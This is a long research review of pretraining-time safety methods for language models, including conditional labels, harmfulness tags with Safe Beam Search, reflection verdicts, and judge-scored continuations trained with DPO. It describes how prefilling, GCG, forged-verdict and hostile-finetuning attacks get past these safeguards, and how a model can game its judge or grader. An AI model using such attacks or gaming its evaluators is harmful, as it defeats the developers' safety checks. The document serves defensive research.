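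Finer labels reduced toxicity less than coarse ones. One variant put either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" in front of the text, which reduced toxicity by 36% in a 357-million-parameter model. Giving the exact score to two decimal places reduced it by only 7%. Each exact score appears much less often in training, and the model has to learn that 0.67 and 0.68 mean nearly the same thing.

The "toxic" label is also more dangerous than the 2023 comparison's "bad" label, which was applied to about 95% of sentences. Only 4.1% of NVIDIA's text scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so if a model learned the labels perfectly, such text would be about 24 times as common after the "toxic" label as in the whole corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can use this label to generate toxic text.

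### Tags scattered through unsafe text

*Safety Pretraining*, the 2025 study by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, combines labels with filtering, rewriting and examples of refusals. The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters. The labels cover a broad range of harmful text, including fraud, hacking and violence as well as abuse.

The researchers had a GPT-4 model rate about 10,000 web texts from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained a small classifier on the ratings. They scored 600 billion tokens with both this classifier and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and kept the higher of the two scores to miss fewer harmful texts. They had also tried Llama models as scorers, but these often rated harmless text as unsafe. For example, one gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

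The researchers kept texts that scored 0 and had a Llama model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 in safer forms, such as lectures and podcasts. The rewritten collection came to more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For texts that scored 4 or 5, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a related request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles on the ethics involved.

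The labels are *harmfulness tags*. The researchers inserted a special token at random positions in each unsafe passage, adding up to 5% of the passage's length. They never put the tag in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

Unlike a "good" label, the tag isn't something a user puts in front of a prompt. Its value lies in the probability the model gives it. If tags fill about 5% of the positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, then an ideal learner that has seen no tag so far predicts one with probability

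$$p(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A tag probability of 0.002 therefore means the model estimates a 4% chance that the passage is unsafe, and 0.03 means a 60% chance, so its next-token predictions also work as a safety classifier.

SafeLM's decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this classifier while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial responses at once, extends each with several likely tokens, and keeps the most probable results. After extending the responses, Safe Beam Search also checks how likely a tag is to come next in each one and discards the half where a tag is most likely. It then keeps the most probable of the rest.

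Because the rule only compares candidates with each other, the search discards half of them even when all are harmless, and continues from the least harmful half even when all are harmful. It also needs a prediction for every extended response before discarding any. With five partial responses and ten possible tokens for each, it would run the model on 50 candidates at every step.

### What the tags add

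The headline result of *Safety Pretraining* is a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. Both figures come from models that the researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests and then finetuned on school mathematics. The ablations add one ingredient at a time:

| Pretraining text | Attack success after finetuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts that scored 0 | 43.8% |
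| Adding rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Changing the text accounts for 18.8 of the 30.4 points. The remaining 11.6 come from the tags and the decoding method together, and the published figures don't separate the two. The tagged model presumably also saw raw unsafe text that the untagged one did not, because the tags go only into unsafe text.

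To test whether the tags have to be there from the start, the researchers also trained a model with tags introduced only during instruction tuning. Its attack success after the mathematics finetuning was about 30%, almost four times as high as with tags in pretraining. However, they say this model had standard pretraining. If that means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in the study, the model also lacked the rewritten texts and refusals, so the two results need different baselines. Late tags lowered attack success from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags with Safe Beam Search lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tags still look better, with a reduction of about 12 points compared with 9, but the difference is much smaller than a factor of four suggests.

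The tags had little visible effect on general ability, though the benchmark table covers only the changes to the text. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with all the rewritten and added material. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, though both scores are low.

Independent tests of SafeLM are less encouraging. Li, Tang and colleagues tested it without Safe Beam Search, writing the first few characters of a harmful answer for it to continue. It complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for their own model, which had ordinary pretraining and safety finetuning. The two models had different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but a model with safety built into its pretraining should have done better. After hostile finetuning, attacks on SafeLM succeeded more than 75% of the time, and more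 than 60% of the time with Safe Beam Search on.

### A verdict after each passage

Li, Tang and colleagues think random placement is the problem, since a tag can appear before the harmful words it is meant to mark. Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, always places the label after the text, as a verdict on it.

The researchers split each document into sentences and joined neighbouring sentences into passages of at most 100 words. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gave unsafe passages a category, such as violence. The researchers inserted the label and any category straight after the passage, between two special tokens. After every "Unsafe" label and its category, they added an end-of-text token to teach the model to stop writing there.

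The cycling post's three sentences total 22 words, so they would form a single passage with one verdict, placed after the advice to replace the cable.

Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens prepared this way, using educational web text that its publishers had already filtered. They also added verdicts to the instruction-tuning data, including one on the user's request at the start of each response. The finished model generates a verdict on the request, writes up to 100 words, generates a verdict on those, and continues or stops.

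Training the model to give safety verdicts during pretraining made it better at recognising unsafe responses. On a mixture of four safety test sets, it recognised 91.22% of them, compared with 80.35% for a model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training, so it missed fewer than half as many. Its teacher, Qwen3Guard, recognised 91.3%, so the model had little left to learn from it, and further improvement might require a better classifier.

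The model also raised more false alarms. When it called a response unsafe, it was right 94.89% of the time, against 97.75% for the model with late verdicts. In everyday use, where nearly all responses are safe, false alarms would make up a larger share of its unsafe verdicts. They did not noticeably hurt ordinary conversation. A judge rated 96.0% of the model's answers to everyday instructions helpful, and it averaged 46.8% on six general benchmarks, compared with 93.7% and 47.6% for the model with no verdicts.

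### Verdicts under attack

The most informative test varied the stage at which the model saw safety labels. The figures show the share of attacks in which a judge found that the model complied, for GCG attacks on two sets of harmful requests and for prefilling attacks.

| Verdicts in | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
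| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Adding verdicts only to pretraining did not help, and on AdvBench the model did much worse than one trained without verdicts. Li, Tang and colleagues explain that pretraining and post-training text look very different, so the behavior doesn't carry over unless the instruction-tuning data also contain verdicts. Most of the protection came from post-training, which lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks by 46.6 points. Adding verdicts to pretraining lowered it by another 10.2 points, preventing more than half of the attacks that still succeeded after post-training.

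This benefit comes partly from more accurate verdicts and partly from the model continuing to give them. The model with late verdicts misclassified harmful text as safe more often than the model with verdicts in both stages, and it was also more likely to stop giving verdicts under attack. Under hostile finetuning it soon stopped giving them, while the other model continued for longer.

In smaller models with 360 million parameters, the shortest interval between verdicts also gave the best protection against all three attacks. Prefilling succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict at least every 100 words, 27% with one every 200 words, 39% with one every 300 and 33% with one every 1,000.

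The researchers repeated the main comparison at four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the model with verdicts in both stages was the most robust at every size. But the models with late verdicts quickly became better judges as they grew, and a very large model might learn almost as much from post-training alone. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models could get much of the benefit from labelling only the later part of the corpus.

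Compute would be a reason to do so. Their pipeline needed about 3,200 GPU hours for 100 billion tokens, so at the same rate a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need about 320,000 GPU hours.

The biggest weakness is that the protection depends on two measures the provider takes against finetuning attacks. The first adds safety examples to the customer's data, and the researchers used only about 30. The second ends every prompt with the token that opens a verdict, so the model must begin with a judgement. Without these measures, attack success rose from zero to 20.75% after harmless finetuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after hostile finetuning. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out both measures, so the method offers an open model little protection against a determined attacker. For dangerous knowledge in open models, Rathi and Radford's token filtering has better evidence.

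In another variant, the researchers followed each verdict with a hint of up to about 15 words describing what the next passage would cover. Prefilling attacks then succeeded only 0.3% of the time, and GCG attacks about 1%. The hints did not make the habit harder to remove. After harmless finetuning without the provider's measures, attacks succeeded 33.5% of the time.

### An invented world of drugs

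The invented drug facts in the previous section come from a test world called MedSafetyWorld. Li, Tang and colleagues built it because nobody can check all the real text a model was trained on, which makes it hard to establish why the model gave a harmful answer.

The simpler version has 10,000 invented drugs, with names like "fluloririn", and 1,500 outcomes, some of them marked as unsafe. A program links drugs to outcomes at random, sometimes one drug to an outcome and sometimes a pair, and templates turn the links into sentences. Each sentence runs in one of two directions:

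| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B causes heart failure |
| From outcome to drug | Blood pressure can be lowered with drug A | Heart failure can be caused with drug B |

Only the bottom right cell counts as harmful. The researchers pretrained their models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text and taught them to refuse the harmful questions. They then attacked the models by prefilling their responses and by finetuning them on harmless data.

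As the previous section described, removing the harmful sentences left attack success rates of 30.6% and 43.2%, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacks cut general accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings worked less well than removing them, with attack success rates of 43.0% and 62.0%, perhaps because a warning still mentions the drug and the injury together.

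Adding verdicts to the text left by the milder filter lowered the rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with general accuracy at 75.0%. The model could still work out the harmful answer, but it usually detected that it was doing so and stopped.

One of the prefilling attacks forged a verdict by starting the response with "Safe". Including verdicts in pretraining apparently made models more resistant to this attack. It worked 44.2% of the time on a model that had learned verdicts only in post-training, and 7.6% when pretraining had included them too. In a harder version of the world, where drugs act through an intermediate change in the body, the rates were 64.2% and 16.8%.

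MedSafetyWorld shows that safe text alone can teach a model something harmful. It can't show how often this happens with real text, where facts are less regular and harm is harder to define. The filtering results also depend on how many of the facts run in each direction, which the researchers chose.

### Before the text or after it

In principle, a label before the text and a label after it carry the same information. Let $c$ be the label and $x$ the passage. The probability of seeing both can be split in two ways:

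$$p(c, x) = p(c)\,p(x \mid c) = p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

In conditional training, the model learns to predict the label and then write a passage that matches it, whereas in reflection it learns to write the passage first and then judge it.

An ideal reflecting model could match the output of an ideal conditional model if a program discarded every flagged continuation and tried again. In the earlier example, ten continuations are equally likely and two of them are insults. After a "good" label, the ideal conditional model gives each of the eight good continuations a probability of 0.125. The ideal reflecting model writes an insult 20% of the time and then flags it. With retries, it would also produce each good continuation 12.5% of the time, taking 1.25 attempts on average. Li, Tang and colleagues don't retry, so in their version 20% of the responses would break off.

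In real models, whether the label comes before or after the text matters a good deal, mainly because of what an attacker can do. A label placed before the text is chosen before the attacker's words arrive. In the 2023 red-teaming, a "good" label followed by a list of email addresses led the model to write more addresses, because the list influenced it more than the label did. A label placed after the text takes the attacker's words into account, so a more blatant attack should be easier to recognise. In one of Li, Tang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to break into a car and supplies the start of an answer. The model completes a short and rather nonsensical step, classifies the passage as being about illegal acts, and stops.

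If a model judges each 100-word passage only after writing it, it can write an insult, a home address, or most of a short recipe before giving any verdict. A provider could hold back each passage until the model has judged it, which would delay the response slightly. The provider can't do this when someone else runs the model.

Reflection also does not improve what the model writes. During pretraining the model learns to imitate unsafe passages along with the rest, and all it can do after producing one is stop. Stopping is the right response to a request for help with a crime, but it suits the tasks in the 2023 comparison less well. A model that stops whenever it writes an untidy line of Python is no use to a programmer, who would rather have a label that makes the next line tidy.

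A developer could use both kinds of label, with a "good" label to steer each passage and a verdict to check it. The variant with hints comes close to this, since a hint describes the next passage before the model writes it, but it describes the passage's subject rather than its quality.

### What developers report

Google may still use labels in pretraining. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family of models, lists "conditional pre-training" and data filtering among its safety methods. It then explains the filtering, a test of how easily the model can be steered towards different viewpoints, and two kinds of post-training, but not what the labels were, how much text carried them or what they achieved. The report gives safety results for the finished models, but these reflect all the methods together.

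The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more conventional approach. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the corpus, then relied on post-training for the rest of their safety work. The report does not mention using labels during pretraining.

If a developer doesn't mention using safety labels, that is weak evidence that it doesn't use them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a review of how developers document their data, found that most don't publish the scripts or results of their filtering, even though filtering is much more common than labeling.

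## Scoring the model's own continuations during pretraining

Filtering, labels and weights change what a model learns from existing text, but nobody scores the model's own writing until training is over. In January 2026, researchers at Meta proposed having the model write continuations during pretraining and a second model judge them.

In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts every token from text that somebody else wrote. When it generates, it has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes that never occur in the corpus. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, raises this problem for post-training methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. If a failure occurs only when the model continues its own text, such training may improve how the model ranks the texts in the set but do little to fix the failure. However, using a fixed set takes less work because it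 doesn't require generating and scoring new text at every update.

### From prefix to update

*Self-Improving Pretraining* (Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2026) cuts each document at a random point. The *prefix* is the text before the cut, and the *suffix* is the 128 tokens after it. The model must write a good suffix, which need not match the original. Later versions of the paper are titled *Self-Improving Training and Thinking* and add work on reasoning.

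The candidates can include the original suffix, a rewrite of it by a post-trained model, and up to 16 continuations generated by the model being trained. A post-trained model judges them. For safety, it gives a yes-or-no judgment on each candidate. For quality, it compares candidates in pairs and scores each by the share of comparisons it wins. For factuality, it uses the original suffix as a reference and gives a candidate 1 if it contains no false statements, 0.5 if it possibly does, and 0 if it definitely does. The researchers trained some models for quality alone and others for quality plus either safety or factuality, adding the two scores.

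Suppose the cut in the cycling post falls after "Anyone who missed that", and the candidates are much shorter than 128 tokens:

| Candidate | Text | Safety | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffix | is a worthless idiot. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite | should look again in better light. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model's attempt | should should the housing cable. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The experiments tested two kinds of update. One raises the likelihood of the best candidate, which amounts to filtering candidates instead of documents. The other, online direct preference optimisation, trains on the best and worst candidates as a pair, which in this example are the rewrite and the insult. Early in training, the original or the rewrite usually scores highest, but the model's own continuations do so more often as it improves.

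### Learning from one pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as reward-weighted regression, a high score without straying too far from a starting distribution. That distribution now comes from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before preference training. The ideal model has the same form as before: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each continuation $y$ by $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ and rescales. If $\rho(y)$ is the ideal model's probability for $y$ divided by the reference model's, the score is

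$$R(y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + C$$

The constant $C$ comes from the rescaling and is the same for every continuation of a given prefix.

Rafailov and colleagues assume that a judge prefers the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(y_w) - R(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both continuations have the same prefix, so the constants cancel. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of this probability, with the model in training in place of the ideal one. If its ratios for the winner and the loser are $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$, the loss is

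$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the polite rewrite a probability of 0.002 and the insult 0.010. At first the model in training is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the rewrite is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the model gives the rewrite 0.004 and the insult 0.0025, so the ratios are 2 and 1/4. With $\beta = 1$, the predicted probability is now 8/9 and the loss is 0.12. The weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.11, so the pair now has little effect on the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same changes would raise the predicted probability only to 0.55, and training would keep raising the rewrite's probability relative to the insult's.

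The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios. It would still be 0.12 if the rewrite had become half as likely and the insult one sixteenth as likely, and the lost probability might have gone to a different insult. Training on fixed pairs could leave this uncorrected, but online DPO samples new attempts from the current model at each step, so the second insult would probably appear as a candidate and lose the comparison.

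### Why the unsafe prefix stays

The rewriter changes only the suffix, so an insult in the prefix stays there and the model learns to write something acceptable after it. Rewriting whole documents, as *Safety Pretraining* does with some unsafe text, would remove the insult too. Tan and colleagues want the model to be trained on continuing unsafe text because users will supply it.

Loss masking also keeps bad text as context, but the model learns nothing where the insult occurs. A rewrite gives it an acceptable alternative to learn.

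The rewriter, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, refused to rewrite unsafe text until it was trained to do so. During this training, it was rewarded for copying safe suffixes exactly and for replacing unsafe ones with text that the judge rated safe and of good quality.

A weakness of this design is that the judge's safety prompt contains only the suffix. "Then connect the red wire" is harmless on its own, so the safety score doesn't penalise it even if the prefix is about building a bomb. The quality score doesn't penalise it either. The judge sees the prefix when scoring quality, but it picks the more coherent continuation, which would favour carrying on with the instructions.

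The method also gives users no way to ask for unsafe text for a good reason, such as writing a villain's lines for a film. Tan and colleagues suggest adding control tokens for such cases and cite the 2023 work on conditional training.

### Gains in a 1.4-billion-parameter model

For their main results, Tan and colleagues took a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining and trained it for 2,000 more steps. They used SlimPajama, a cleaned web corpus, for quality and factuality. For safety, they selected unsafe documents from the less filtered RedPajama corpus.

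The quality column below gives the share of comparisons in which a model's text beat the starting model's. The benchmark column averages scores on eight general tests. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Quality | Benchmarks | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 47.6 | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| More imitation, SlimPajama | 49.0 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 76.9 |
| Trained for quality, SlimPajama | 86.3 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
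| Trained for factuality, SlimPajama | 84.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| More imitation, RedPajama | 54.5 | 47.9 | 40.8 | 75.5 |
| Trained for safety, RedPajama | 73.6 | 49.1 | 38.0 | 91.1 |

The paper's reported gains of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety are relative to the starting model's scores, which rose from 42.3 to 57.6 and from 76.9 to 91.1. The abstract also describes the 86.3% as an improvement, but it is a win rate against the original model, so a model no better than the original would score 50%.

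The safety gain looks larger when measured by failures, because the unsafe share fell from 23.1% to 8.9%. More than half of the gain may not have required a safety score, since training for quality alone raised safety by 8 points. More imitation of the same clean text left safety unchanged. Imitating cleaner text is roughly what filtering does, though 2,000 steps may be too few to change behavior learned earlier in training.

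Unlike most of the objectives in the 2023 comparison, this one raised general benchmark scores. However, the model trained for safety became less factual. Tan and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants a model to be both safe and factual has to reward both qualities.

Safety remained lowest on requests that were themselves harmful. XSTest mixes such requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On its unsafe half, the share of safe responses rose only from 39.5% to 49.0%. On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it rose from 88.1% to 96.0%. None of these tests involved searching for prompts that would make this particular model respond unsafely, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform under red-teaming.

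The factuality average is harder to interpret because it mixes win rates with other scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and much larger base model, averages only 26.3, well below the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model, yet it does better than that model on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. The trained model also improved on TruthfulQA, from 22.4% to 27.7% on one version. This is better evidence than the average that its factuality improved.

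### Rewrites, attempts and the judge

Tan and colleagues varied the candidates and the kind of update in the safety experiments:

| Training | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the rewrite, no judge | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Imitate one attempt, no judge | 2.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Imitate the better of rewrite and one attempt | 49.0 | 51.8 | 85.0 |
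| DPO, original and one attempt | 55.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| DPO, 16 attempts | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| DPO, original and 16 attempts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |
| DPO, original, rewrite and 16 attempts | 72.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 |

The model that imitated its own unscored continuations had the best safety score because it had collapsed into producing meaningless sequences of words and symbols, which contain nothing unsafe.

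The main safety result used the model's 16 attempts without rewrites, and adding rewrites slightly lowered the score. Imitating rewrites, with no judge during training and no attempts by the model, achieved about two thirds of the safety gain, so a developer who cares mainly about safety could get much of the benefit by rewriting the suffixes once. The model's own attempts made a much larger difference to quality, but only with DPO. When the update only imitated the winner, adding an attempt to the rewrite did not help.

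More attempts generally gave better results. In the quality experiments, the win rate rose from 69.9% with two attempts to 75.5% with four, 84.3% with eight and 86.3% with 16. Safety improved less steadily, from 82.5 with one attempt to about 85 or 86 with two, four or eight, and then to 91.1 with 16.

Extra attempts might help safety partly because DPO can learn about safety only when the winner is safe and the loser isn't. If 30% of attempts are unsafe, two attempts include one of each kind 42% of the time, while 16 attempts almost always include both. If only 3% are unsafe, two attempts include both kinds 6% of the time, and 16 attempts do so 39% of the time. A larger group therefore matters most late in training, when unsafe attempts have become rare.

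### Starting from random weights

Tan and colleagues also trained the same architecture from scratch on the unsafe documents, for 21,000 steps with at most one attempt per prefix. They maximized the likelihood of the winner instead of using DPO, perhaps because a network with random weights makes a poor reference model. The quality scores are again win rates against the original Llama model.

| Training from scratch | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
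|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the original suffix | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| Imitate the rewrite | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Judge picks original or rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Judge picks attempt or rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Rewrites account for 11.5 points of the 12.3-point gain in safety, so judging the model's own continuations added almost nothing to safety here. Judging them improved quality on ordinary prefixes, but on unsafe prefixes the model did better when the judge chose between the original and the rewrite.

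All four models wrote much worse text than the original Llama, and probably trained on too little text to become good base models. If the batch size stayed at 256, as in the main experiments, they trained on about 690 million suffix tokens. The 2023 models had less than a tenth as many parameters and trained on almost five times as much text. Weak models can also get misleadingly high safety scores. The imitation model trained from scratch on unsafe documents scored higher than the fully pretrained Llama (85.2 against 76.9), presumably because garbled text is rarely judged unsafe. The experiment shows that the method can run from the first step of pretraining, but not that a full run would produce a good model.

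### The cost of judging

Each prefix has 16 attempts, which make 120 pairs to compare. At 256 prefixes per step, 2,000 steps require about 61 million comparisons, and the model in training must generate about a billion tokens, while the suffixes themselves contain only 66 million. Applying the same settings to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would require more than nine trillion comparisons.

Comparing every attempt with a single fixed candidate would take much less compute, but with eight attempts it lowered the quality win rate from 84.3% to 72.1%. Although Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining, they argue that it may still be worthwhile as compute becomes more plentiful and developers run out of new text. They also suggest using only originals and rewrites at first, to avoid generating attempts while the model still writes badly.

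The method also needs a capable post-trained model before pretraining starts. The "self-improving" in its name refers to each generation of models helping to train the next, but the experiments used judges with 8 billion and 120 billion parameters to train a model with 1.4 billion. The experiments don't test whether a judge can improve a successor as capable as itself, which is what a leading developer would need.

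Tan and colleagues argue that the gains are more than a transfer of ability from a larger model, because their small model's text beat that of Llama 3.1 8B. But this doesn't rule out transfer as the full explanation, because the quality judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that is 15 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B and, unlike it, had post-training.

### Passing on the judge's mistakes

Because the judge scores the model's own continuations, the model can generate text that the judge wrongly rates highly, and training then makes such text more common. Keeping the model close to the reference model gives some protection, because its output stays nearer to the kind of text the judge can score reliably.

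GPT-OSS-120B judged the candidates in the main quality and factuality runs and also graded the results. With eight attempts, a model trained for quality with GPT-OSS-120B as judge won 84.3% of comparisons graded by GPT-OSS-120B, while one trained with a specially trained Llama judge won 72.1%. GPT-OSS-120B may be the better judge, since the model trained with it also scored higher on benchmarks with right answers, 51.1 to 49.6. But part of the 12-point gap could come from training a model to suit its grader. The safety results are more convincing because the Llama judge guided the training and GPT-OSS-120B did the grading.

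The Llama judge, too, was trained on the output of other models. For quality, it was trained on original suffixes paired with versions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama had deliberately spoiled. Before this training, it did little better than chance because it tended to pick suffixes that felt complete over ones that fitted the context. Afterwards it was right more than 90% of the time on such pairs, though the flaws in a small model's own writing may be harder to spot than deliberate damage. For safety, the larger Llama labelled each text eight times and the researchers kept only unanimous cases, which removes random errors but not those the larger model makes every time.

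Factuality scores can depend on which model is the judge. When Tan and colleagues used the same prompt to have two models check 200 original suffixes, GPT-OSS-120B found definite falsehoods in 21% and GPT-4o in only 2%. To make the judge more reliable, they told it to treat the original suffix as true. As a result, if a web page gives the wrong date for a battle, the judge may penalise a model for writing the right one.

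### Rewards for correct prediction

Several methods from 2025 also use reinforcement learning in pretraining, but they reward a model for predicting the corpus. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have a model reason before it predicts what comes next, and give it a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a piece of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the true next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards the prediction of whole segments and needs no human annotation. These methods are meant to improve reasoning. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues that they are limited by using prediction as a stand-in for a real reward. Their rewards also don't depend on whether the text is good or bad. For example, if reasoning raised the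 probability of "idiot" in the cycling post from 0.1 to 0.4, *RLP* would give it a reward of ln 4, about 1.39.

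## Feedback from the start or only at the end of training

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus is expensive. A developer could save most of the cost by training the model to imitate raw text and using preference scores only near the end of the run. Korbak and colleagues tested this in 2023, and researchers have since varied the timing of other safety measures in larger models.

### Imitation first, feedback for the rest

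Korbak and colleagues took the imitation model for each task after 50% and after 90% of its 3.32 billion training tokens. From each point, they continued training on the remaining tokens with each of the five feedback objectives. These finetuned models were trained on the same text in the same order as the models that had feedback from the start.

The researchers compared them with conditional training throughout, which had been the best objective overall. No finetuned model matched its misalignment score on any task, and the gap was large on toxicity and personal information. The paper gives exact scores only for personal information:

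| Tokens of imitation | Tokens with feedback | Misalignment score | One detection per |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| 2.97 billion | About 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

The paper's text gives the length of the shorter finetuning as 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the whole token budget, so the intended figure is almost certainly 330 million. The text also describes feedback during pretraining as two to three times as effective as the shorter finetuning, but the scores in the table differ by a factor of about 1.8.

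Starting early tended to help more when the objective worked well. This is unsurprising, since using an objective for longer makes little difference if it barely changes the model's behaviour.

Korbak and colleagues repeated their automated search for bad prompts on models that used conditional training either throughout or only at the end. On personal information, the search took ten rounds against the model with feedback throughout to reach the score it reached in one round against a finetuned model. Feedback throughout always beat feedback on the last 330 million tokens. It usually beat feedback on the last half too, but the gains in robustness were clear only on toxicity and personal information, not on Python style.

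### Problems with the 2023 test

The biggest problem is that the models that started receiving feedback later also received less of it. The model finetuned for the last tenth of training had a tenth as much as the model with feedback throughout. Korbak and colleagues themselves conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. This difference in quantity matters for the claim that bad habits are hard to unlearn, but not for a developer deciding how much of a corpus to score, who is choosing between more and less feedback anyway. Testing the claim would require giving two models the same amount of feedback, one early and one late, and nobody did this in 2023.

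Conditional training was also at a disadvantage in the shorter runs. The "good" and "bad" labels are new to a model being finetuned, so the researchers had to add them to its vocabulary. To disturb the model as little as possible, they started each label's embedding at the average of all the other embeddings plus a little noise. Alignment and capability still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, which is 6% of the longer finetuning run but almost a third of the shorter one.

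On the personal information task, the training settings may have favoured using feedback from the start. In the longer runs, conditional finetuning used a fifth of the pretraining learning rate and batches twice as large, so the model took half as many steps, and each step was smaller. These settings would leave more of the imitation model's behaviour unchanged. But on the toxicity task, finetuning used the same settings as pretraining, and the gap between the two approaches was still large.

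Korbak and colleagues gave finetuning a generous share of the training budget, either 10% or 50%. They point out that finetuning in other published work used between 0.1% and 1.6%.

Their finetuning still differs from what developers do after pretraining, because the models kept learning from scored web text and Python files rather than from examples of a good assistant. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is much closer to standard practice, but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised finetuning. They report no figures for it, so it's unclear whether the method failed or needed more tuning. Tan and colleagues later improved safety with only 2,000 steps of training after ordinary pretraining, which suggests that late feedback can help more than the 2023 test implies.

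None of the 2023 models went through post-training as an assistant. If post-training brought all of them to the same low misalignment score, it would hardly matter which ones had received feedback from the start.

### Starting partway through pretraining

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, varying when they added the ingredients of *Safety Pretraining*: rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals, moral education and, in one set of models, harmfulness tags. They added these at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe.

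A late start in this study differs from one in the 2023 study because no model here first imitated raw web text and then had to be corrected.

The table shows which starting point gave the safest model. Safe Beam Search is a decoding method that discards partial responses likely to be followed by a harmfulness tag.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | At the start |
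| After instruction tuning | After 20% or 60% | At the start |
| After finetuning on mathematics | After about 20% | At the start |
| Attacks with GCG | Little difference | After 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, moderately delaying the feedback helped, but after the mathematics finetuning, the best starting point was closer to the early end of the range. This fits the idea that later training more easily removes behaviour that a model learned late, although the effect is not strong enough to make 0% the best starting point.

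Safe Beam Search needs good predictions of the tag, and a model that has seen tags from the beginning has had more training in predicting them. Sam and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate safe text from unsafe text. These worked best on the models with the earliest start, especially when the corpus included tags. Surprisingly, those models were not the most robust to GCG attacks under Safe Beam Search. Sam and colleagues give no specific explanation for this.

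The effects on capability were small:

| Safety text starts | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Almost all of the advantage of an early start comes from the two tests shown separately, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. On the other five tests, every model averages between 47.5% and 48.4%, with no trend. General knowledge may be better because the rewritten texts contain facts that a filter would have removed.

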